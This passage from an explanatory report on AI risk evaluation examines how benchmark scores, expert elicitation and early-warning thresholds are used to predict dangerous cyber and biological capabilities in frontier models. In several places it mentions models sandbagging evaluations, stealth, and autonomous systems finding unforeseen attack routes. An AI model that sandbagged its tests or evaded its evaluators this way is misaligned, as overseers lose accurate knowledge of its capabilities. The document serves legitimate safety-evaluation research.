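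A smaller trial on computer attacks used a knowledge test that nearly every model passes. Three older models all scored above 98% on it, so their knowledge scores could not have predicted the difference in their defence scores, which ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

The defence scores also depend on software outside the model. Three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the rounds, probably because a filter removed the reply, and the scoring counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 overall but 72.8 when Jin and colleagues counted only scenarios with at least one visible reply. Part of the correlation between knowledge and defence may therefore reflect which companies run strict filters, and the correlation could change as soon as a company altered its filter.

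### How far to trust the automated judge

Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the attack dialogues and 50 of the answers to harmful requests, without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed closely with one another, with coefficients of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 means perfect agreement. The judge ranked the items roughly as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were higher than the experts' by 23.8 points out of 100 for defence and 18.4 for harm.

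Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct this. The judge's defence score was typically 3.5 points above the experts' in dialogues they considered safe, but 46 points above in unsafe ones. For harm, the judge's scores were close to the experts' on the most dangerous answers but exaggerated the danger of harmless ones. Jin and colleagues sensibly use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

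Even the ranking for harm is uncertain. Compared with five alternative judges, GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher, but answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. The average harm scores of all twelve models lie within 8.6 points of one another, so this bias could reorder much of the ranking. Noise in a measure also tends to weaken its correlations, so the weak correlations with harm may partly reflect an unreliable judge rather than separate abilities.

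### A profile or a single score

Jin and colleagues report each model's results as a profile instead of adding them up. They argue that a sum would have no meaning because the units differ. The knowledge score is on a logarithmic scale, defence and harm are measured in points on different scoring guides, and the refusal rate is a proportion. They also argue that each stage alone can mislead. A knowledgeable model may refuse to help, and a model that usually refuses may give very dangerous answers when it doesn't.

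Two models can have similar expected harm even when one gives more harmful answers. Expected harm here is the average harm of a model's answers multiplied by the share of requests it answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every request with an average harm of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to answer 10.5% of requests, but its answers averaged 77.1, for an expected harm of 69.0. A persistent attacker who can rephrase refused requests would prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, despite the nearly equal totals.

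A single number also doesn't show the choices made in scoring. If empty replies count as safe, Claude Opus 4.8 has an expected harm of 63.9, below GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Ignoring the filter and counting empty replies as average answers raises the figure to 77.2, above GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

Quantities in different units can be combined once someone has worked out how each affects the probability of harm, as an insurer combines a driver's age with the price of the car. The obstacle for AI models is that nobody has established those effects. A decision about release is a single yes or no, so a decision-maker who receives only a profile still has to weigh its entries, perhaps without noticing how. It is better to publish the profile along with any total and the rule that produced it.

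### Asking experts about one step

Where the statistics are missing, evaluators can ask experts to translate a score into a probability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, criminals send targeted deceptive messages to a large American company, install malware, spread through its systems, and steal data or money. The experts estimated the chance of success at the malware step, assuming the criminals had already got in and had full access to a language model. Professional forecasters had put the chance without a model at 25%.

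The researchers chose five Cybench exercises that the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts how likely the criminals were to succeed if it was the hardest exercise the criminals' model could solve. The experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise it. Under this procedure, known as the IDEA protocol, experts discuss their estimates to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but they do not have to agree. The researchers averaged the final estimates.

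The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Most of this range comes from disagreement between the two groups of experts. On the easiest exercise, nearly all the estimates were within a few points of the baseline. On the hardest, the three experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other both gave 38%. The average of these five estimates is 58%, about 12 points from the nearest one.

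The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves difficult problems would help them a lot. The second thought that hacking exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware must handle many connected problems at once. Murray and colleagues call this distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and argue that building more exercises of the same kind won't close it. This seems right, because both groups knew exactly what the hypothetical model could do and still disagreed about what would follow.

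Agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because members heard one another's reasons before giving their final answers. In the more pessimistic group, one expert moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth exercise after discussion, while the other two gave 60%. The sample was also tiny, as seven experts finished the workshop and the researchers excluded two who had misinterpreted the question. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate with each exercise because they came in order of difficulty. But the average estimate for an exercise that took the fastest team 123 minutes was no higher than for one that took 42, and one expert explained that the longer exercise was more tedious but required less creativity.

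### From one step to a whole attack

Later the same year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete attacks. The team is based at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. The attacks range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected yearly damage is

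number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Small changes in these factors can produce a large change in the total because the factors are multiplied together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each attack five times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If a model raises the first two factors by 20% each, the success rate by 30% and the damage by 10%, the total rises to $20.6 million. Errors multiply too, so overestimating each of the four factors by 25% would make the estimated total 2.4 times the true one.

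The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says that a direct mapping from capability to risk would be preferable, but relies on expert judgement instead, as the nuclear industry does. The factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities whose arrows point to it. Here the arrows run from a model's results on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, to the number of attackers, the damage and each step of the attack. Experts estimate the probability that each step succeeds, given the model's score and success at the previous step, and the network multiplies these probabilities, as the milestone method does.

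To get a distribution for the total damage, the researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times. They take all the values in each draw from one expert. This is a good choice because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts within a draw would hide how much their totals differ.

Nine of the 43 invited experts worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels, and gave a best guess, a range and a level of confidence every time. They then discussed the estimates and made them all again. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also prompted a language model to answer as five kinds of security expert, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

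The models used at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. A model that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and several of their findings support that advice:

- Human experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.
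- The simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human ones on probabilities, on average, but some of their estimates for quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total damage estimated by the humans could be more than ten times as large.
- The two scenarios in which AI reduced the damage, espionage and ransomware against large companies, were partly artefacts. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they expected little change.

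The choice of benchmarks is a deeper problem. The largest increase was in phishing, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. The simulated experts justified this increase by noting that existing models can write personalised emails and research their targets. That is reasonable, but it is not based on the models' hacking scores. For this scenario, the benchmark is mainly a rough sign of general capability, so a model that was excellent at hacking but poor at persuasion would get much the same estimate as one that was good at both.

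### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

To predict uplift between trials, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes fitting a formula to the results of past experiments:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × benchmark n

U is the uplift ratio for a new model, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in a benchmark score. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions. For cyberattacks, they might include tests of coding and exploit writing. Evaluators would run a new experiment only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. Test designers could also use the formula to find the benchmarks that best predict uplift, which are the ones worth improving.

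Very little data exists for this estimate. A table in the same paper lists nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, eight of them on biological, chemical or similar weapons. Four of the nine don't report how many people took part, and only one has released its data. Together they yield nine uplift ratios. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per predictor, so nine ratios are too few to use even one benchmark as a predictor.

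Uplift experiments are also hard to compare. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.5 when people drafted plans to acquire biological weapons and 1.82 when they worked out how to reconstruct a virus. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 1.5 and 1.32 on the same two tasks. A model's benchmark scores are the same in both experiments, so a formula based only on those scores would predict the same uplift for both. The formula would also need to include the task, the participants and the time allowed, and fitting it would require more experiments. The contrast is greater between computer-based biology tasks, where uplift was large, and the laboratory trial, which had a null result.

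Correlated benchmarks further reduce the precision of each estimated β. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the average on the leaderboard discussed earlier, the variance of each β is about 2.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Predictions may still be good for models similar to those in the data, but they become unreliable for new models with an unusual mix of skills or with scores above any in the data, which are the models evaluators most want to know about. The formula also cannot use the infinite ratio that results when nobody succeeds without help.

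A formula fitted to harmless tasks would still need evidence that it applies to harmful ones. The paper proposes checking this by comparing proxy tasks with harmful tasks on 18 features, such as complexity and the chemistry knowledge they need. Its standard for a good proxy is inconsistent. In the main text, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in new data, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which corresponds to only about 6%. In a worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but the same illustrative coefficients would give a proxy with no similarity a 68% chance. The example therefore shows how the calculation works and is not evidence that a real proxy is valid.

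### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Transparency | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | A prior, and pass rates for models with and without the ability | High, since anyone can change a number and recalculate | Guessed or outdated pass rates; counting similar tests as separate evidence |
| Correlation across models | Dozens of models with scores for the skill, the harmful ability and general capability | High if the scores are public | Mistaking general capability for a specific link |
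| Predicting uplift from benchmarks | Dozens of comparable experiments with people | High for the formula, low if the experiments are secret | Predicting beyond the models and tasks in the data |
| Expert judgement | A detailed scenario and many hours of experts' time | Moderate, since experts can give reasons but others can't recalculate their judgements | Shared assumptions about what a score means; errors that multiply across factors |

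For most severe harms, expert judgement is the only one of these methods that evaluators can use now without inventing data. It is most useful for finding out what people disagree about. In the malware study, the useful result was the disagreement over whether hacking exercises resemble real malware work, because an experiment could help settle it. Researchers could give people of modest skill the tasks that criminals would likely attempt, let half of the participants use a model, and compare the results with each side's predictions.

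Bayes' rule would make the experts' estimates easier to check. An evaluator could ask experts how often models with and without the harmful ability would pass a test, rather than asking directly for the probability of harm, and then replace their answers with measured rates as results come in. This is already partly possible for computer attacks, because evaluators can use simulated networks to see which models can finish an attack. Experts who forecast those results would also build a track record, which for the AI Security Institute would include its failed prediction that no 2026 model would solve its hardest network. Estimates about biological weapons will probably never have a comparable test.

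## Using enabling capabilities as early warnings

A developer can act on a model's enabling-capability score without knowing exactly how strongly it predicts harm. The developer picks a score in advance and decides what to do when a model reaches that score, such as running more expensive tests or tightening security.

To use an enabling capability as an early warning, a developer first has to choose the dangerous level, the point at which a model would need protections that do not exist yet. It then has to estimate how long those protections will take to build, which sets the safety buffer. It also needs a test that models are likely to pass at least that long before they reach the dangerous level. Finally, it should decide how it will respond before seeing any results, because a team about to release a product has strong reasons to explain away a bad result.

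Suppose, with invented numbers, that models at the dangerous level score about 80% on a set of hacking exercises, that scores rise by 5 points a month, and that new protections take three months. The trigger should then be 65%. If scores rise by 15 points a month, it should be 35%. A buffer measured in points is only as reliable as the forecast used to set it, and scores can rise fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 to 76% in November. At that pace, a 15-point buffer would last less than a month.

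The dangerous level also depends on how much harm the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to new laws, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A trigger for the smaller harm would probably have to be set at a lower level.

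### Cheap tests first, or the harmful capability itself

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that developers trailing the leading companies can adapt. It has three tiers. The general capability threshold is a set of scores on broad tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, below those of the best models of early 2024. The pre-hazard thresholds are scores on easy-to-run tests in each dangerous area, such as questions about laboratory protocols, well below what human experts achieve. A model has to stay under all these scores, and the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. The last condition is sensible because a specialised model could be dangerous even with mediocre general scores.

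If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer tests it against the third tier, the hazardous capability thresholds. For weapons, this might mean asking people without technical expertise to do safe but representative tasks with and without the model. The developer may use easier tasks that are necessary for causing the harm, but has to show that the model can't do them even after serious elicitation, including training it to attempt harmful tasks. The developer repeats these tests whenever a new model uses at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every six months.

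METR also wants developers to publish two scores for each hazard: the score below which they are confident a model is not dangerous, and the score they would expect a dangerous model to get. The gap between them is the safety buffer, and outsiders can judge whether it is wide enough. But METR leaves the threshold scores blank for developers to fill in. The leading models passed the early-2024 level long ago, so the first two tiers are now useful mainly to developers well behind the frontier.

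Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies less on enabling skills. Its early-warning tests target the threat scenarios themselves. It defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes, and sets an alert threshold slightly below each level so that a model is unlikely to reach it before the next full assessment.

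| | METR's template | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What gives the warning | General benchmarks and cheap tests of related skills | Tests of the harmful capability, with a cut-off below the dangerous level |
| Use of general benchmarks | A high enough score starts the expensive tests | A large enough change can lead to a new assessment |
| First response | More intensive testing | An assessment of how close the model is, then a response plan |
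| When testing is repeated | At four times the effective compute, and at least every six months | When a new version is materially more capable |

Google DeepMind's approach does not require estimating how well an enabling score predicts a harmful one. But it can give a warning only if models develop part of the harmful capability before all of it. On the AI Security Institute's hardest network, models made no partial progress before one solved it, so an alert threshold on that test would have given no warning.

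The company's response plan also leaves room for judgement. If a model reaches an alert threshold but assessors think it is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the threshold. This is a reasonable way to handle a false alarm, but a developer could also use it to postpone an expensive response. In the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the new version an improvement but criticises its dependence on internal judgement with little external accountability.

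### Skills that are harmless in themselves

OpenAI divides capabilities into tracked categories, which have thresholds called High and Critical, and research categories, which don't. To be tracked, a capability must meet five criteria, which include being measurable and having a plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI says some research categories "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against other risks.

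Long-range autonomy, which is close to what earlier sections called long-horizon planning, is a research category. It matters mainly in combination with other capabilities. If a model with long-range autonomy is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. Sandbagging is another research category. If a model sandbags, OpenAI would either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume the highest score the model might be capable of.

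OpenAI tracks AI research as its own category, although it is an enabling capability in most threat scenarios. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI describes this threshold as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the Critical threshold will require, so High serves as an early warning for Critical.

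Google DeepMind also has a level for stealth and situational awareness, an enabling capability. It is one of the "tracked capability levels" the company introduced in April 2026 for risks that are significant but less than severe. A model that reaches this level gets periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including risk from some uses inside the company.

Anthropic used to treat several simpler skills as precursors to a broader threshold for autonomy. The version of its policy that METR quotes links capability thresholds to required safeguards, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so that version is a poor guide to what the company does now.

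OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but in August it announced that it would revise the framework.

### How long a buffer has to be

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, and the test always detects an enabling skill if it is present. The skill could appear at any time between two tests, so it could go undetected for up to three months. The table compares a harmful ability that appears two months after the skill with one that appears nine months after it.

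| | Two-month gap | Nine-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any warning | 67% | 100% |
| Time left after the warning | 0 to 2 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Chance of at least three months to respond | 0% | 100% |
| Chance of any warning if each test misses the skill 30% of the time | 47% | 97% |

With the two-month gap, the harmful ability arrives before the next test a third of the time. Testing every month would guarantee a warning but leave only one to two months to respond. To be sure of enough time, the developer needs a gap at least as long as the testing interval plus the response time. If the response takes three months, a two-month gap is too short however often the developer tests, and the developer needs an easier test that models pass sooner.

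The 97% in the last row comes from three chances to detect the skill and assumes that the misses are independent. If the evaluators use the same poor prompts each time, all three tests could fail together, and the chance of a warning would be only 70%.

### How testing effort affects detection

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of imperfect testing. The model places all dangers on one scale, from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples, and orders tests by the level of danger each can detect. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. In the model, tests can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there, so the estimate cannot be too high.

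How often it is too low depends on the detection rate k, which measures how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If k is the same everywhere and the true level is y, then

P(estimate ≤ x) = e^(−k(y − x))

This is the chance that the tests detect nothing between x and y. Two results follow. On average, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k, a shortfall that statisticians call bias. And once a model has passed a danger threshold T, the chance that the evaluator has noticed is

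P(noticed) = 1 − e^(−k(y − T))

Doubling the detection rate therefore halves the shortfall and squares the chance of missing the crossing, so an 8% chance falls to less than 1%.

Bova and colleagues mostly set the threshold at 5 and vary how they allocate testing effort. The figures below use detection rates that reproduce the paper's results.

| Detection rate | Average shortfall when the true level is 5 | Chance of having noticed by level 6 | Chance of still not noticing at level 10 |
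|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 | 86% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.8 | 39% | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 0.5 | 86% | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.8 | 39% | 41% |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 3.9 | 10% | Under 0.1% |

In the last row, the developer has put nearly all its effort into tests of severe danger. It will eventually notice that a model has crossed the threshold, but at the moment of crossing it estimates the danger level at about 1 on average, when the true level is 5. Without cheaper tests of lower levels, it doesn't see the danger rising and has no reason to prepare. In the fourth row, the developer stops building tests soon after the threshold and may never notice the crossing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers.

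This advice seems right, but the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer a detection rate from either of the two real sets of evaluations they looked at. They also expect some of their assumptions to fail in practice. A single scale can't represent alternative routes to a harm, and the formula treats the tests as independent. If there were a 10% chance that the model was sandbagging on all of them, the chance of missing the threshold would be about 10% in the first row as well, however many tests the developer ran.

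### The four premises

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, doubt that anyone can rely on such warnings. They list seven assumptions that developers make when they use current tests to forecast what future models can do. These can be condensed into four premises: the harm requires certain enabling capabilities, evaluators know which ones, evaluators can test for them, and models acquire them early enough for someone to act. If any of these is false, a low score doesn't show that it is safe to train a more capable model.

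They accept the first premise in some cases. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But they argue that nobody can rigorously justify the premise in general, partly because a third factor could produce both capabilities at once. General capability is an obvious candidate. Even so, two skills with a common cause may appear at different times. Models usually manage an easier task before a harder one, so an evaluator can often get an earlier warning by choosing an easier test.

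The second premise requires evaluators to have thought of every relevant route to the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might eventually be able to justify this premise for misuse, because developers only have to foresee what human attackers could find. They consider this infeasible for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system could exploit a route no human had noticed. Models found their own way through the AI Security Institute's unplanned network, which makes this worry more concrete.

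Weak elicitation threatens the third premise. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A developer with a trigger at 50% would have passed the model on the first result, although it could already score well above the trigger.

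Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to predict whether the gap in the fourth premise will exist or how large it will be. How much of a gap a developer needs depends on the risk. If the danger is misuse, the developer can discover a harmful ability after training and not release the model, provided nobody steals it. If the danger is a misaligned model, training and internal use may already be dangerous, so the warning has to come from an earlier model.

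Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulators should make developers state and justify these assumptions, and should halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Their criticism is strongest against a developer who treats a low score on an enabling test as proof of safety. It is much weaker against using high scores as warnings, because a high score can still be a good reason to prepare. They think developers should probably keep running the tests.

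### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's ratings provide a rare set of dates for checking the fourth premise. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

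| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on a capture-the-flag test |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI says it is planning as though each new model could reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
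| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |

The first Critical rating came almost seven months after the first High one, but OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical after only six months. A developer that tested every six months, the longest interval METR's template allows, could have found a High model at one test and a possibly Critical one at the next.

A High model can already help decisively with attacks, so these dates don't measure the gap between an enabling capability and a direct one. The capture-the-flag scores are closer to a test of an enabling capability. They rose sharply about three months before the High rating, and OpenAI gave public notice two months before it. The notice was shorter for biology, where, according to Axios, OpenAI warned of a High rating in June 2025 and released a model with that rating in July.

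The dates are also those of the rating decisions, and the models may have gained the abilities earlier. The February rating was a precaution, so that model may not have been High, and the true interval would then be shorter. It would also be shorter if Astra became Critical some time before anyone tested it, and longer if an earlier model was High without anyone noticing. One case is not enough to tell whether seven months is typical.

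OpenAI had not finished preparing when the second warning came. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many of these workloads were still on hold eleven days later. OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, so it's unclear how much of the disruption the Astra results caused. More notice would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build the required security controls sooner.

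The break-in happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical, and Astra was not involved. The damage was far below what OpenAI counts as severe, but a trigger for catastrophic harm evidently gives no protection against smaller harms that occur before it is reached.

The Critical rating has since come to set conditions on release more than prevent it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a second Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The release came 90 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI says the new model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

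### False alarms and misses

Enabling skills are often useful for harmless work, so tests of them will produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of a medium-difficulty test, a pass raised the probability of the harmful ability only to 21%, so nearly four in five alarms would be false.

Whether that is too many depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a response costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. Responding is then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, so a pass on this test would easily justify it. Real responses can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. No developer would accept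 such measures every time a model got better at programming.

METR's template handles this well, because a high score on an easy-to-run test leads only to better tests. The developer saves the most demanding protections for models that may actually have the harmful ability. The second round of testing takes time, though, so the buffer has to cover it as well as the time needed to put protections in place.

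Besides costing money, repeated false alarms would make later warnings easier to dismiss. Bova and colleagues warn that developers under a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal. Competition adds to the temptation because, according to Google DeepMind, some protections are worth much less to society if other companies don't adopt them.

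Making a trigger more sensitive prevents some misses, but not those where the harm happens by a route the trigger doesn't cover. In the example of stolen customer records, the developer would need one trigger for finding software flaws and another for deceiving employees. If nobody has listed a route, the first warning may be an incident after release.

### Telling governments early

Pistillo and Stix's proposal that developers report enabling skills before release would also give governments some of this notice. In Apollo Research's description of how this could work, government AI safety institutes, or similar bodies such as the EU's AI Office, would receive the reports. The closer a skill was to the red line, the more strictly an institute would protect the information, classifying it if necessary. Institutes would also alert one another, provided the recipient could keep the information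 secure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would lead the first attempt at agreement among developers.

Current practice is much more limited. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. By then an institute would have little time to prepare. OpenAI told the public about Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level. That was admirably fast, but the disclosure also concerned the harmful capability itself.

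There are good objections to earlier reporting. A report that a model has most of the skills needed for an attack, and which ones it lacks, would be useful to anyone thinking of stealing the model, and each institute that receives the report adds to the risk of a leak. Institutes could also get so many reports about generally useful skills that they overlook the important ones. Voluntary reporting might discourage testing, because developers that test more will have more to report, and a developer that runs no tests can truthfully say it has found nothing. Institutes may also lack the power to act on a warning.

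Requiring every leading developer to run the same tests would remove much of the advantage of not testing. Developers could report scores routinely and send an urgent notice only when a model passed an agreed threshold. The institutes would then learn how fast scores normally rise, and could recognise a jump like the one from 27% to 76% in time to investigate its cause.
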